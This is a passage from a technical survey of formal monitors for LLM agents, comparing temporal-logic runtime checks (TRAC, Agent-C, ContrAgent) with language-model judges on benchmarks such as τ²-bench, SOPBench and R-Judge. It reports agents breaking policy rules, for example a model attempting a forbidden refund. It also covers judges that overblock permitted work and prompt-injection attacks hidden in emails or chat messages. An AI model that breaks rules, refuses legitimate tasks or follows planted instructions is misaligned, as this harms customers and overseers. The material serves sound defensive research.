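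Bauer and Falcone overlooked this in the 2011 version of their paper. According to their main theorem on progression, the correct verdict is "undecided" whenever the remaining formula is neither true nor false. In the journal version, Bauer and Falcone (2016) acknowledge the exceptions but call them "more of theoretical than practical merit". That may be right for single rules, since few people would write a rule that contradicts itself. But conflicts like the one about disputed invoices are easy to miss in a long list of rules written by different departments.

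Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, progress the formula and then use a satisfiability checker to test whether any continuation of the trace could satisfy what remains, and whether any could violate it. They prove that this always gives the correct verdict for LTLf, the version of the logic for finite traces.

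Their monitor has four verdicts instead of three because it divides "undecided" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated", depending on whether the log would comply if it ended there. In the dispute example, the joined formula becomes permanently violated as soon as the dispute begins. Separate monitors could not give this warning, because the agent can still comply with either rule by itself. The shop may therefore want to monitor the rules jointly as well as one by one.

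### Compiling the formula to an automaton

The more common method is to compile the formula to an automaton before reading any log. An automaton for the refund rule needs three states: waiting, satisfied and violated. It starts in the waiting state, moves to satisfied at an approval or to violated at a refund without one, and then stays there. The invoice rule needs two states, which record whether the agent owes a payment.

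These states correspond to the formulas in the progression table. R is the waiting state, and "F paid and I" is the state in which the agent owes a payment. Progression in effect computes each state only when the log reaches it. Xiao and colleagues describe their rules as automata, but their program stores the remaining formula and progresses it, so the time per step doesn't grow with the length of the log.

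A program that builds the complete automaton can mark in advance every state from which no continuation complies, so it can report a violation as soon as compliance becomes impossible. Reading a log is also fast, since each step only requires looking up the next state. However, building the automaton can take time and memory that grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression for AI systems. It lets a company add or remove a rule without rebuilding anything, and a person can read the remaining formula. They also use that formula to remind an agent of its duties before it breaks them. Rules would be nearly as easy to change with a separate small automaton for each one, but people would need labels to read the automaton's states.

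Winkler and colleagues compared the methods on 8,108 pairs of a formula and a trace, with a limit of three minutes per pair. About half of the pairs used formulas from a competition for programs that construct systems from specifications. In the rest, each formula combined many constraints that a program had extracted from a business-process log. Progression with satisfiability checks finished 18% more pairs than the automaton method. On pairs that both finished, the automaton method was about twice as fast. Klassen and McIlraith, who worked on this comparison, also helped develop TRAC.

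The difference was greater for the business processes. Of 3,637 pairs, the automaton method finished 2,621 and progression finished 3,535. Almost all of the automaton method's failures occurred while it was building the automaton. A combined method, which starts with progression and switches to the automaton if it is built in time, finished 3,577. Winkler and colleagues also tested 36 problems with arithmetic, such as a rule that a value must keep rising. Progression solved 32 and the automaton method solved 19.

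Most single rules for AI agents are far smaller than these formulas. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), the hand-written safety rules for two agent benchmarks each compiled to an automaton with two to four states. A shop that checks its refund and invoice rules separately could therefore use either method. The choice would matter more if the shop combined hundreds of rules to find conflicts early. In the competition set, progression did better on formulas with more than about 80 propositions. A labelling function for that many propositions would also have more chances to make mistakes at every step.

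## Do formal monitors find violations that language-model judges miss?

A company could give a language model the log and the rules in English and ask which rules the agent broke, without using formulas or monitors. Researchers call a model used this way a language-model judge. Alamdari and colleagues compared such judges with TRAC, their algorithm in which a language model only labels individual steps and a monitor computes the verdict by progression.

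### The auditing experiment

The logs came from language-model agents in the same three simulated worlds as the labelling tests. The agents knew the rules but sometimes broke them. In the trucks world, they had to deliver 20 packages under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. The cooking game had four rules and the science game had five. Some rules are awkward to check. For example, the cook may take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps, so an auditor can't report a breach until those steps have passed.

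Every auditor received the same logs and had to name the rules that each action broke. Alamdari and colleagues tried four types:

- a judge with the log and the rules in English
- a judge that also saw one to three examples of compliance and violation for each rule
- a judge with those examples and a correct list of the propositions true at each step
- TRAC, with a language model as its labelling function.

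Each auditor's score was its F1, which combines precision (the share of reported violations that are real) with recall (the share of real violations that the auditor reports). Over 40 runs, TRAC scored highest in all three worlds. With a small model as its labeller, it matched or beat the largest models as judges. It scored higher than the judges even in the trucks world, where the labels were less than 80% accurate. The judges both missed violations and flagged actions that complied.

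The judge with correct labels didn't have to recognise any events, because its prompt listed them and told it to trust the list. Yet the labels did not reliably improve its score, which suggests that judges have trouble combining events over time as well as recognising them.

### How fair was the comparison?

The auditors were scored against TRAC's verdicts on which actions broke a rule, computed with exact labels from the simulators. This is less circular than it sounds, because with perfect labels the verdicts follow from the formulas.

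The judges never saw the formulas. If an English rule had two reasonable readings and a judge chose the one that the formula didn't express, the judge lost marks. TRAC used the same formulas that determined the correct answers, so it could lose marks only through bad labels.

The answer key also came from the version of TRAC that resets after each final verdict. A reset can produce a false violation, as it did with the shop's approved refund. A judge that correctly found no violation would then be marked wrong.

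Alamdari and colleagues tested whether wording explains the judges' errors. They described each of seven temporal patterns in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula. None of the three formats reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain all the errors.

The judges also had no tools. A judge that could write and run a short program might have done much better, but that program would itself be a formal monitor. Alamdari and colleagues suggest having language models write monitors as code.

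### Tests of temporal reasoning alone

In a second set of experiments, Alamdari and colleagues tested only reasoning about the order of events. They generated traces of random events, such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". Such events are trivial to label, and because they are random, a model can't predict what comes next, as it might predict that a payment follows an invoice. The models only had to classify complete traces as satisfying a rule or not. Half of the traces satisfied it, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

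The simple rule was F(A and X F B), which means that A happens at some point and B happens at a later step. The complex rule was a tree of alternatives. For example, a toucan appears, followed by a crane or a pelican. A crane is followed by a hawk or a parrot, and so on, giving 16 possible paths that all end with a deer.

The researchers made the task harder in three ways:

- They increased the gap between relevant events from 1 step to 1,000.
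- They increased the number of rules to check at once from 1 to 20.
- They described more and more objects at each step, most of them irrelevant.

Smaller models did worse on the simple rule in all three tests. Their accuracy began to fall at a gap of about 10 steps and dropped almost to the level of guessing. Frontier models handled the simple rule well over long gaps and with many objects, but their accuracy fell on the complex rule in all three tests.

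In the test of gaps, a longer gap also made the whole trace longer, so part of the decline may come from the trace's length rather than the distance between two events in it. This hardly matters for an auditor, because real logs with long gaps are long too.

The shop's refund and invoice rules are closer to the simple rule than to the tree, so a frontier judge could probably check them in a single chat, even by the standards of these experiments. The risk of error grows with the number of rules. If a judge is right about each rule 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 20 rules right on one log is about 36%.

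The tests did not include TRAC because it would have made no mistakes with correct labels. On a real log, it would need a labelling function, which could make errors, so assuming a perfect score somewhat overstates its accuracy.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Newer models would presumably stay accurate over longer gaps and with more rules, but it is less clear whether the decline would disappear or only start later.

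In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.5. Their own system divides the work much as TRAC does, but without temporal logic. A language model answers small yes-or-no questions about a log, and a program called a solver combines the answers. In one of their examples, a customer has $800 for a trip and wants her hotel booking to start on the day her flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but it books the hotel from 15 March and the flight lands on 16 March. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge could overlook the one-day difference, which a solver would detect if it had both dates.

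They applied each method to logs from seven agents on three benchmarks, which cover unsafe behaviour, constraints on everyday tasks such as food delivery, and deception. Averaged over the agents, the accuracies were:

| Benchmark | Judge alone | Judge that can run Python | Solver-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe behaviour) | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench (everyday constraints) | 66% | 70% | 75% |
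| Deceivers (deception) | 65% | 75% | 94% |

Python helped the judge, but the solver-based check was still more accurate. "Accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of three language models, which examined each log three times and decided by majority. Claude Opus 4.5 was on the panel, yet as a judge it agreed with the panel only about two-thirds of the time or less. Either the panel's verdicts were noisy or the judge worked under worse conditions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

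There is also indirect evidence from models acting as agents. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, procedures that required between 2 and 50 tool calls, and checked the traces against formulas. Every model did worst on the rules about the overall order of calls. This suggests that order remained difficult for models released in 2026, although a model that can't keep to an order may still notice when another model breaks it.

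### Two very different scores on R-Judge

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent, their supervision system, on R-Judge, a collection of 571 finished logs of agent behaviour, of which 301 are unsafe and 270 safe. They derived the rules from R-Judge's own list of risks. ContrAgent had an average F1 of 91.8%, with a precision of 97% and a recall of 87%. GPT-4o, as a judge, scored 74.4%, and people scored about 89%.

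The formal monitor ContrAgent outperformed an old language-model judge with a plain prompt, but AgentAuditor, a judge that uses a Gemini 2 model and looks up similar past cases, outperformed ContrAgent. The result therefore doesn't show that formal monitors are better than judges in general.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, had far less success on the same 571 records. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval or consent before a type of risky action, such as deleting data or transferring money. Together, the rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records but also 16.3% of the safe ones, which gives an F1 of about 34%.

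Both groups used temporal logic, so much of the difference must come from their rules. Kekatos and colleagues wanted rules that anyone could reuse, and chose the words that identify each type of action before looking at any results. Xiao and colleagues fitted their rules to the risks that the benchmark covers. This is legitimate, since a company would also write rules for its own product, but a score on records from another source would better show how well such rules work beyond the benchmark.

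Only 2 of the 571 records contain an explicit approval, which limited what the general rules could do. A rule that requires approval before a deletion flags nearly every deletion. The temporal part of the formula therefore has almost no effect, and a list of dangerous words would have given much the same verdicts.

### One rule about text and tool calls

Xiao and colleagues also checked 4,464 traces from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. The benchmark scores an agent by its outcome, mainly whether the company's database ends in the right state. Besides the outcome, the researchers checked whether the agent had followed 37 rules from the companies' written policies.

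Each agent tried each task four times. In the table, the first number is the percentage of tasks where the agent got the right outcome all four times. The second is the percentage where it also never broke a rule.

| Agent | Retail | Airline | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 / 0 | 36.0 / 0 | 25.4 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 / 46.5 | 40.0 / 28.0 | 19.3 / 12.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 38.6 / 13.2 | 26.0 / 14.0 | 17.5 / 2.6 |
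| o4-mini | 45.6 / 41.2 | 38.0 / 30.0 | 26.3 / 12.3 |

Claude 3.7's zeros depend on a single rule. All three policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, and Claude 3.7 did this in 97% to 99% of its successful attempts. Without that rule, its score for procedure as well as outcome rises from zero to 59% in retail, 26% for the airline and 19% in telecoms. The gap between this score and the one for outcome alone almost disappears in retail, but about 10 percentage points remain for the airline and 6 in telecoms.

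The rule, G(not (text and tool_call)), also doesn't depend on the order of turns, so a filter that looks at one turn at a time could check it. The largest number in the study is therefore weak evidence for the value of temporal logic.

The other agents provide better evidence. For example, in 46% of its successful telecoms attempts, o4-mini took an action before it had looked up the customer's data usage. The outcome score doesn't reflect this violation of order. However, the measure is strict. An agent that randomly breaks some rule in one attempt out of ten would have a violation on about a third of tasks after four attempts.

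Two of the three researchers, Xiao and Liu, are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, which develops software for enforcing rules on AI agents. ContrAgent's code is based on the company's open-source program. They therefore have an interest in showing that agents break rules and that a monitor can detect it. They have published their code, so others can repeat the checks.

### Judges found the same kind of violation

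The τ²-bench result shows that outcome scores miss violations, but not that judges miss them, because Xiao and colleagues ran no judge on those traces. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) had already used judges on the same benchmark in *Willful Disobedience*. In their system, AgentPex, a language model extracts the rules from an agent's instructions, and GPT-5 mini checks each trace against them.

The judges found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome score. They also recorded 449 breaches of the rule about text and tool calls in Claude's 140 traces, 29 in GPT-4.1's 144 and none in o4-mini's. Without a temporal-logic formula, they found seven ordering violations in which o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity.

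It is hard to tell how many violations the judges missed. Sharma and colleagues had people review 15 of the judges' evaluations, but only two were of traces that the judges had passed. In the other 13, the judges had reported violations, and none was a false alarm. Sharma and colleagues also ran the judges only once per trace, so they don't know how much the scores would vary from run to run.

A monitor is also much faster. AgentPex needed about nine calls to a language model, 139 seconds and two cents per trace. ContrAgent typically needed 0.6 milliseconds per tool call, not counting the time someone spent writing and reviewing its rules. A shop with a few hundred chats a day can afford two cents each and might well prefer a judge to writing formulas. A company that has to check every call before it takes effect would instead favor a monitor for its speed.

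### When the violation lies in the meaning

Language-model judges have their clearest advantage over formal monitors when a violation depends on what a message means. For example, an agent may make every tool call in the right order and still give a customer dangerous advice. Xiao and colleagues report that the violations ContrAgent missed in R-Judge's unsafe records depended on meaning in this way. Kekatos and colleagues attribute their low detection rate mostly to cases such as leaked private information, misinformation and unsafe advice.

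One airline trace from Sharma and colleagues' study contains both kinds of violation. A customer asked the agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent canceled the right two flights but told her that her itinerary "now makes more sense". The airline's policy forbids subjective comments, so the judge marked this as a minor violation. No fixed test of tool calls could have found it, and a list of forbidden phrases would soon be incomplete. The agent also wrote text and called a tool in the same turn four times, and a program could have counted those violations.

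The judge's third criticism of this trace, that the agent did not look up the bookings again after cancelling them, is more doubtful. That step came from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task. Checking again may be sensible, but an auditor would want to know whether the airline required it.

Sharma and colleagues suggest using programs to check the rules that a machine can decide exactly, and language models to judge the rest. TRAC can also divide the work within a single rule. In the warm greeting example, a language model judges the warmth and the formula checks the order.

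## Can violations be prevented while the system runs?

A monitor placed between an agent and its tools can refuse a call before it takes effect. Whether this prevents a violation depends on the rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a system's steps and halt the system when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has three limits:

- It watches one run at a time, so the rule must apply to each trace separately.
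- It can't see the future, so it has to stop a trace that breaks the rule so far, even if a later step would have put things right.
- It has to act after finitely many steps, so every violation must show up by then.

Every rule that it can enforce is therefore a safety property.

A monitor can enforce the shop's refund rule by blocking every refund call until the supervisor approves. A blocked call issues no refund, so the trace still complies. The monitor can't enforce the invoice rule this way, because an agent that has not paid yet may still pay later, and there is no call to block. Halting the agent would only ensure that it never pays. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

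A monitor can't make an agent meet a deadline by halting it. "The shop pays within thirty days" is a safety property, but the clock keeps running after the agent is halted, so the monitor can only report the breach on day 31. If the deadline counts the agent's own steps, so that payment must come within five actions of the invoice, the monitor can halt the agent after the fourth action. This prevents a violation of the formula but leaves the courier unpaid.

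Later researchers studied monitors that can also insert actions, and proved that they can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The shop could have a program pay every invoice that is still open on day 29. This would work as long as the account has enough money, but the program would be doing the agent's job. If the agent itself has to pay, the shop can remind it, set a deadline and detect breaches, or check the log for violations at the end.

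### Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C to check each tool call while a language model generates it. Its rules use words such as "Before" and "After" instead of the LTL operators. The shop's refund rule could look like this:

Before(refund(order = x), True, approve(order = y), x == y)

Before the agent calls the refund tool for an order x, it must have called the approval tool for the same order. "True" means that the rule covers every refund, without further conditions. A rule can also refer to what an earlier tool returned, such as "approved", or to facts in the shop's database.

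When the model proposes a call, Agent-C works as follows:

1. It reads the tool's name and arguments, and looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who owns the order.
2. It adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula.
3. A solver searches for a continuation of the trace that satisfies all the rules.
4. If the solver finds one, the tool runs. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.
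5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C puts an error message with possible reasons into the model's prompt.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can delete the faulty call and let the model continue. Commercial providers don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the start. Kamath and colleagues tried both methods on the small model Qwen3-8B. The agent never broke a rule with either method, but completed 42% of a set of retail tasks with deletion and 37% with repeated prompting.

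The Agent-C paper also proves that if a trace complies, meaning that some continuation of it satisfies the rules, it still complies after any call Agent-C allows. For finished sessions, the proof covers only those that end normally. If the agent tries to finish before meeting a duty, such as paying the courier, Agent-C can't force it to act and ends the session with an error status.

The tests used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with a language model playing the customer. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the rules. All figures in the table are percentages.

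| Tasks | Model | Followed the rules, without Agent-C | Task success, without Agent-C | Task success, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93 | 77 | 80 |
| Retail | GPT-5 | 92 | 71 | 74 |
| Retail | Qwen3-32B | 38 | 26 | 53 |
| Retail | Qwen3-8B | 23 | 11 | 42 |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 42 | 44 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 71 | 38 | 43 |
| Airline | Qwen3-32B | 35 | 17 | 36 |
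| Airline | Qwen3-8B | 35 | 12 | 39 |

With Agent-C, every model followed the rules 100% of the time. Task success also rose in every row, by up to five percentage points for the two commercial models and by much more for the open-weight ones. This is partly because a session without Agent-C counted as a failure if the agent broke a rule, even if the customer got what she wanted.

For each domain, Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 tasks in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 24% of the retail tasks and carried out the forbidden request in 29%. In one task, the customer demands a refund to her PayPal account, but she paid by credit card. Claude tried to issue the refund, although the policy in its prompt forbade it. Agent-C compared the account with the shop's record of the order and blocked the refund, and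 Claude passed the case to a human. With Agent-C, no model carried out a forbidden request.

AgentSpec, an earlier system, uses rules with three parts: an event that triggers a check, the conditions to test and the action to take if they hold. With Qwen3-32B, it raised compliance to 84% on retail tasks and 79% on airline tasks. Its task success rate was 37% in retail, well below Agent-C's 53%, and 39% in airline, slightly above Agent-C's 36%. Kamath and colleagues note that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the data behind the tools, such as the owner of an order. They wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison themselves, so AgentSpec's developers might have achieved better results with it.

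### ContrAgent

Xiao and colleagues write each rule for ContrAgent as a contract, with an assumption about what the agent's environment must provide and a guarantee about what the agent must do in return. For example, a contract may assume that the shop's policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and require the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit. A session satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. An auditor can therefore tell an agent that broke a rule from one that received bad data.

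For each call that the agent proposes, ContrAgent takes these steps:

1. It runs its fixed tests and updates its counters as if the call had happened.
2. It progresses the assumption and the guarantee by one step.
3. If neither has become false, the tool runs.
4. If the guarantee has become false, ContrAgent removes the call from the trace. Depending on the contract, it then blocks the call, redirects it to a safer one or refers it to a human.
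5. It tells the agent which contract was involved and, where it can, what to do next.

Suppose the supervisor has approved a refund and the contract caps refunds at $42. If the agent proposes $50, the guarantee becomes false, so ContrAgent blocks the refund before it reaches the payment system. ContrAgent also checks what a tool returns and can withhold a result that breaks an assumption, but withholding the result doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

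Some duties require an action at the next step, as in G(refund → X confirmation). After a refund, ContrAgent asks the agent for the confirmation and rejects every other call. Like Schneider's seller, the agent can still end the session without doing its duty.

Because ContrAgent checks each contract separately, it can miss conflicts between rules, like the one about disputed invoices. For example, it might allow a refund that requires a confirmation message even though another rule already forbids the agent from messaging that customer. Agent-C would block the refund because it looks for a continuation that satisfies all the rules.

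Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Each domain has a written procedure that permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was tested on 40 tasks per domain. In the table, success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the violation was prevented.

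| Method | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

ContrAgent's advantage over prompting was largest when the procedure was long. With ten or more constraints, an agent with the procedure in its prompt completed 18% of the permitted tasks, because it refused too often, while an agent with ContrAgent completed all of them. With one or two constraints, both methods prevented every violation, but the agent completed more of the permitted tasks with prompting (87%) than with ContrAgent (78%). A shop with just the refund rule and the invoice rule might do well enough by writing them into the prompt, at least with a capable model.

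Safety with prompting depends on the model. When Xiao and colleagues switched to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 94% to 45%, while safety with ContrAgent stayed at 98%. Success with ContrAgent still fell from 90% to 68%, because the monitor can stop an agent from breaking rules but doesn't make it better at its task.

### Acting on a predicted violation

Agent-C and ContrAgent wait until the agent proposes a forbidden call. Alamdari and colleagues extended TRAC, their monitoring algorithm, to intervene earlier. At each step, the extended version works as follows:

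1. It has the agent's model generate several possible continuations, each a few steps long.
2. It labels each continuation and progresses the rule through it.
3. It takes the share of continuations that break the rule as its estimate of the risk.
4. If the estimate reaches a threshold, it intervenes before the agent acts.

For example, if the agent issues a refund before approval in three of ten continuations, the estimated risk is 30%. With a threshold of 20%, TRAC would intervene.

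Alamdari and colleagues looked three steps ahead and tried three interventions:

- Resampling: the model generates five possible outputs, and TRAC picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Reminding: TRAC adds the rest of the formula to the prompt in English and tells the model to make sure that it complies.
- Switching: a second copy of the model chooses the next action, with instructions to follow the rules and no mention of the task.

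The researchers ran each method 40 times in each of the three simulated worlds from their auditing experiment. The agents saw the rules at every step even without an intervention. For every combination of model and world, at least one intervention reduced the violation rate, and task performance did not fall significantly. No single intervention was the right choice everywhere, so a company would have to test them on its own product. The researchers chose models weak enough that violations would not be rare, so the benefit for a stronger model could be much smaller.

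Early warning is most useful when a violation becomes unavoidable before it happens. For example, if a cook must cut something within four steps of taking the knife, a predictor can remind it while there is still time.

The method doesn't help with the invoice rule, since no continuation of finite length can violate it. It also often misses rare violations. If an agent would break a rule in 1% of continuations, ten samples will contain no violation about 90% of the time. The samples also leave out new input, such as anything a customer or supervisor might say in the meantime. TRAC's intervention makes a violation less likely, but TRAC doesn't block an action that still breaks a rule.

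ProbGuard also intervenes when a predicted risk reaches a threshold. Xiao and colleagues say it makes the prediction using a learned model of the agent's behaviour. This probably takes less computing at each step than sampling from the agent, but someone has to collect examples of that behaviour first, and perhaps again whenever the company changes the agent.

### What "100% conformance" means

Agent-C's 100% figure follows from its design. Given the proof, a lower figure would have pointed to a software error or to something outside the proof's assumptions, so the result is good evidence that the program works as intended. How well the agent behaved overall depends on the rules, the record of tool calls and the data the solver received.

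A monitor can only enforce rules that someone has written down. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench sessions in which an agent had done something forbidden, and their contracts caught 75% of them. They attribute the misses to gaps in what the contracts cover. Bad labels were not the cause, since correcting the most influential proposition raised the figure by only 0.3 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent in the live test, the contracts caught only 55% of 95 such sessions. The 98% safety in the live test may therefore not carry over to a wider range of tasks.

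The monitor also has to observe every relevant action. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if someone has identified all the ways the system can send one. If the shop's agent can issue store credit as well as refunds, someone has to decide whether store credit needs approval too.

Even a complete record of tool calls may not show what happened outside them. Some of the policies in Agent-C's tests require the customer's explicit confirmation. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that only records this confirmation in the trace. The check confirms that the record exists but relies on the agent to record the confirmation truthfully. A shop could get stronger evidence by having the customer press a button.

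Enforcing rules about past events also requires reliable information about those events. Kekatos and colleagues say that trustworthy records of where information came from are a prerequisite for enforcing such rules. Agent-C's proof assumes that no other process changes the data behind the tools. In a real shop, a supervisor might withdraw an approval just after Agent-C has looked it up, and the refund would still go through. ContrAgent likewise relies on the surrounding software to report events correctly.

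### Overblocking

A monitor could enforce the refund rule perfectly by refusing every refund. Schneider notes that a monitor for a stricter rule also enforces the original one, and that the strictest rule forbids everything. A safety score therefore means little without a measure of how much legitimate work still gets done.

In the SOPBench test, the second language model reached the same safety as ContrAgent, but the agent completed only 24% of the permitted tasks. Kamath and colleagues saw a similar loss with DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether an agent follows a policy. With Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, DynaGuard raised compliance from 38% to 77%, but task success fell from 26% to 10%. Neither judge would have been of much use to a shop, though newer ones may be better calibrated.

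ContrAgent rarely blocked anything it should have allowed. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from agents built on 23 models, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe sessions for 19 models and at most 4.5% for the other four.

Formal monitors can still block acceptable actions if the formula is too strict. If the shop's formula requires a fresh identity check before every task, the monitor will correctly block an agent that checked only once, even if the manager meant one check to be enough. Agent-C also discards a call if its solver can't find an answer within two minutes. This is cautious, but to the customer it looks like a refusal to help.

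### Do blocked agents recover?

Schneider's monitor halts the system. This could itself cause harm, for instance by stopping a customer-service agent after it has cancelled an order but before it has refunded the customer. The newer systems instead reject the call and let the agent try something else.

Agent-C's results suggest that agents stopped from breaking a rule can often find a permitted way to finish the task. Without Agent-C, Qwen3-32B followed the rules in only 38% of the retail tasks, so it could not have succeeded in more than 38%. With Agent-C, it succeeded in 53%, so it must have completed a good share of the tasks where it would otherwise have broken a rule.

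However, agents don't always try again after a blocked call. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, success fell from 90% to 83% under ContrAgent. Xiao and colleagues explain that the agent was told the call had been blocked and could have retried, but did not.

Replaying logs can't show whether violations can be prevented while the system runs, because the recorded agent never sees the block. Xiao and colleagues replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads. For GPT-4o, ContrAgent would have cut the attackers' success rate from 47.7% to 11.1% and the share of ordinary tasks completed from 72.6% to 71.8%. These figures count a task as failed once ContrAgent blocks a call in it, so a live agent might have done better. But the contracts' list of legitimate recipients and other targets came partly from the benchmark's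 own solutions, and a company would have to draw up such a list itself.

### Delay

Enforcement time varies widely between the systems. ContrAgent typically took about a tenth of a millisecond to check a call on SOPBench. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds to complete an ordinary task with Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds without it. Some of the extra time was probably spent on steps that the unrestricted agent had skipped, such as checking the customer's identity. A customer in a chat would notice the delay, although the agent was already slow without Agent-C.

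Predictive TRAC is likely to be the most expensive per step because it has to run the agent's model many times before each action. Ten continuations of three steps each would take 30 extra outputs. A company could run the continuations in parallel to save time, but would still have to pay for them. This would be a waste for the refund rule, because a gate can stop an unapproved refund when the agent requests it.

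## Can compliance be proved before an AI system is deployed?

Blocking a forbidden call while the agent runs takes time and can leave a customer with a half-finished task. If the shop has a mathematical model of its agent, it can use model checking to find out before release whether any run of the model breaks a rule. Model checking covers every run of the model, even if there are infinitely many, while testing covers only some.

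### Model checking a refund agent

Suppose the agent receives a request, waits for the supervisor's approval, issues the refund and closes the case. A developer has added a shortcut that lets it refund the customer immediately if the supervisor is away. The model has four states:

| State | True in this state | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Request | nothing | Request, Approved, Refunded |
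| Approved | approval | Refunded |
| Refunded | refund | Closed |
| Closed | closed | Closed |

The rule is (not refund) W approval. A model checker looks for a violation in four steps:

1. It negates the rule. A trace breaks the rule exactly when it satisfies (not approval) U (refund and not approval), which means that a refund comes with no approval at or before that step.
2. It turns the negated rule into an automaton. The automaton starts in the state *watching* and stays there while neither proposition is true. A refund without approval moves it to *broken* for good. An approval ends its run, because the trace can no longer break the rule.
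3. It combines the model with the automaton. Each state of the combination is a pair, such as (Request, watching), and both parts move together.
4. It searches for a run from the starting pair that reaches *broken*.

From (Request, watching), the agent can stay at Request, which leads back to the same pair. If it moves to Approved, the automaton stops, so that branch contains no violation. If it goes straight to Refunded, the next pair is (Refunded, broken). The checker then reports a counterexample, the run that goes from Request to Refunded to Closed and stays at Closed forever, so the developer can see which transition to remove.

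Without the shortcut, no run reaches *broken*, which proves that the model satisfies the rule. The supervisor may take one step or a million to answer, but each step of waiting returns the model to the pair (Request, watching), so the checker needs to examine that pair only once.

Model checking can also prove or refute liveness properties, which no monitor can refute from an unfinished trace. Suppose the agent must eventually close the case, written F closed. The model allows the agent to stay at Request forever, and the checker reports this loop as a counterexample. The shop could add a time limit or assume that the supervisor always answers eventually. If it relies on that assumption, the rule is guaranteed to hold only if the supervisor does answer.

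### Models of real agents

Building a model by hand is laborious, and the model may not match the software. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts one automatically from agents built in any of four frameworks, where developers already describe an agent as a graph of steps. It then combines the graph with an automaton for each rule and searches for a path that violates the rule, as above.

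The researchers tested the program on 18 small workflows they had written themselves, some with deliberate defects. In one, the program found a path on which the agent drafts an email and no human reviews it. Ten random runs of that workflow had all missed this path. The study shows that the program can find such defects, but it doesn't show how common they are in real products.

One of their example policies, "Deploy approval", is written as deploy → F approve. This requires an approval after the deployment, so a workflow could satisfy it by deploying first and getting approval later.

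Some agents write a new plan for each task instead of following a fixed workflow. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks such plans before the agent calls any tool. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence in which one language model writes the plan as a short program and a second model, which has no tools, reads any untrusted text.

In one example, the plan is to read some chat messages, have the second model extract Bob's email address from them, and then send him a message. An attacker could have planted a false address in the chat, so the plan breaks the rule G(send_message → recipient_trusted). The checker returns the run that leads to the violation, and the system describes this run to the first model and asks it to repair the plan.

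Nikolaou and colleagues could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in advance. The other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file. The checker treats any loop in a plan as if it could repeat any number of times. It may therefore reject some safe plans, but it won't miss a violation that appears only after many repetitions.

They also wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts. One has the same form as the invoice rule and requires the agent to resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. The checker rejected all seven plans they had deliberately made unsafe. However, the rule described as "Human approval before strong action" requires only that the agent has called the tool that requests approval. Their safe plan calls this tool and then disconnects a computer without checking the answer. Unless the tool itself stops the plan after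 a refusal, the proof shows only that the agent asks for approval.

### When behaviour is random

A language model can respond differently to the same request, so the shop might settle for a rule such as "the chance of an unapproved refund is at most 1%". To check this rule, the shop needs a Markov decision process, which is a model made up of states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each possible next state after each action. The checker computes the highest probability of a violation over all ways of choosing the actions.

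Suppose that while a request is open, the customer can either wait or press the agent for the money:

| Customer's action | Supervisor approves | Nothing happens | Agent refunds without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 50% | 49.8% | 0.2% |
| Presses | 50% | 49% | 1% |

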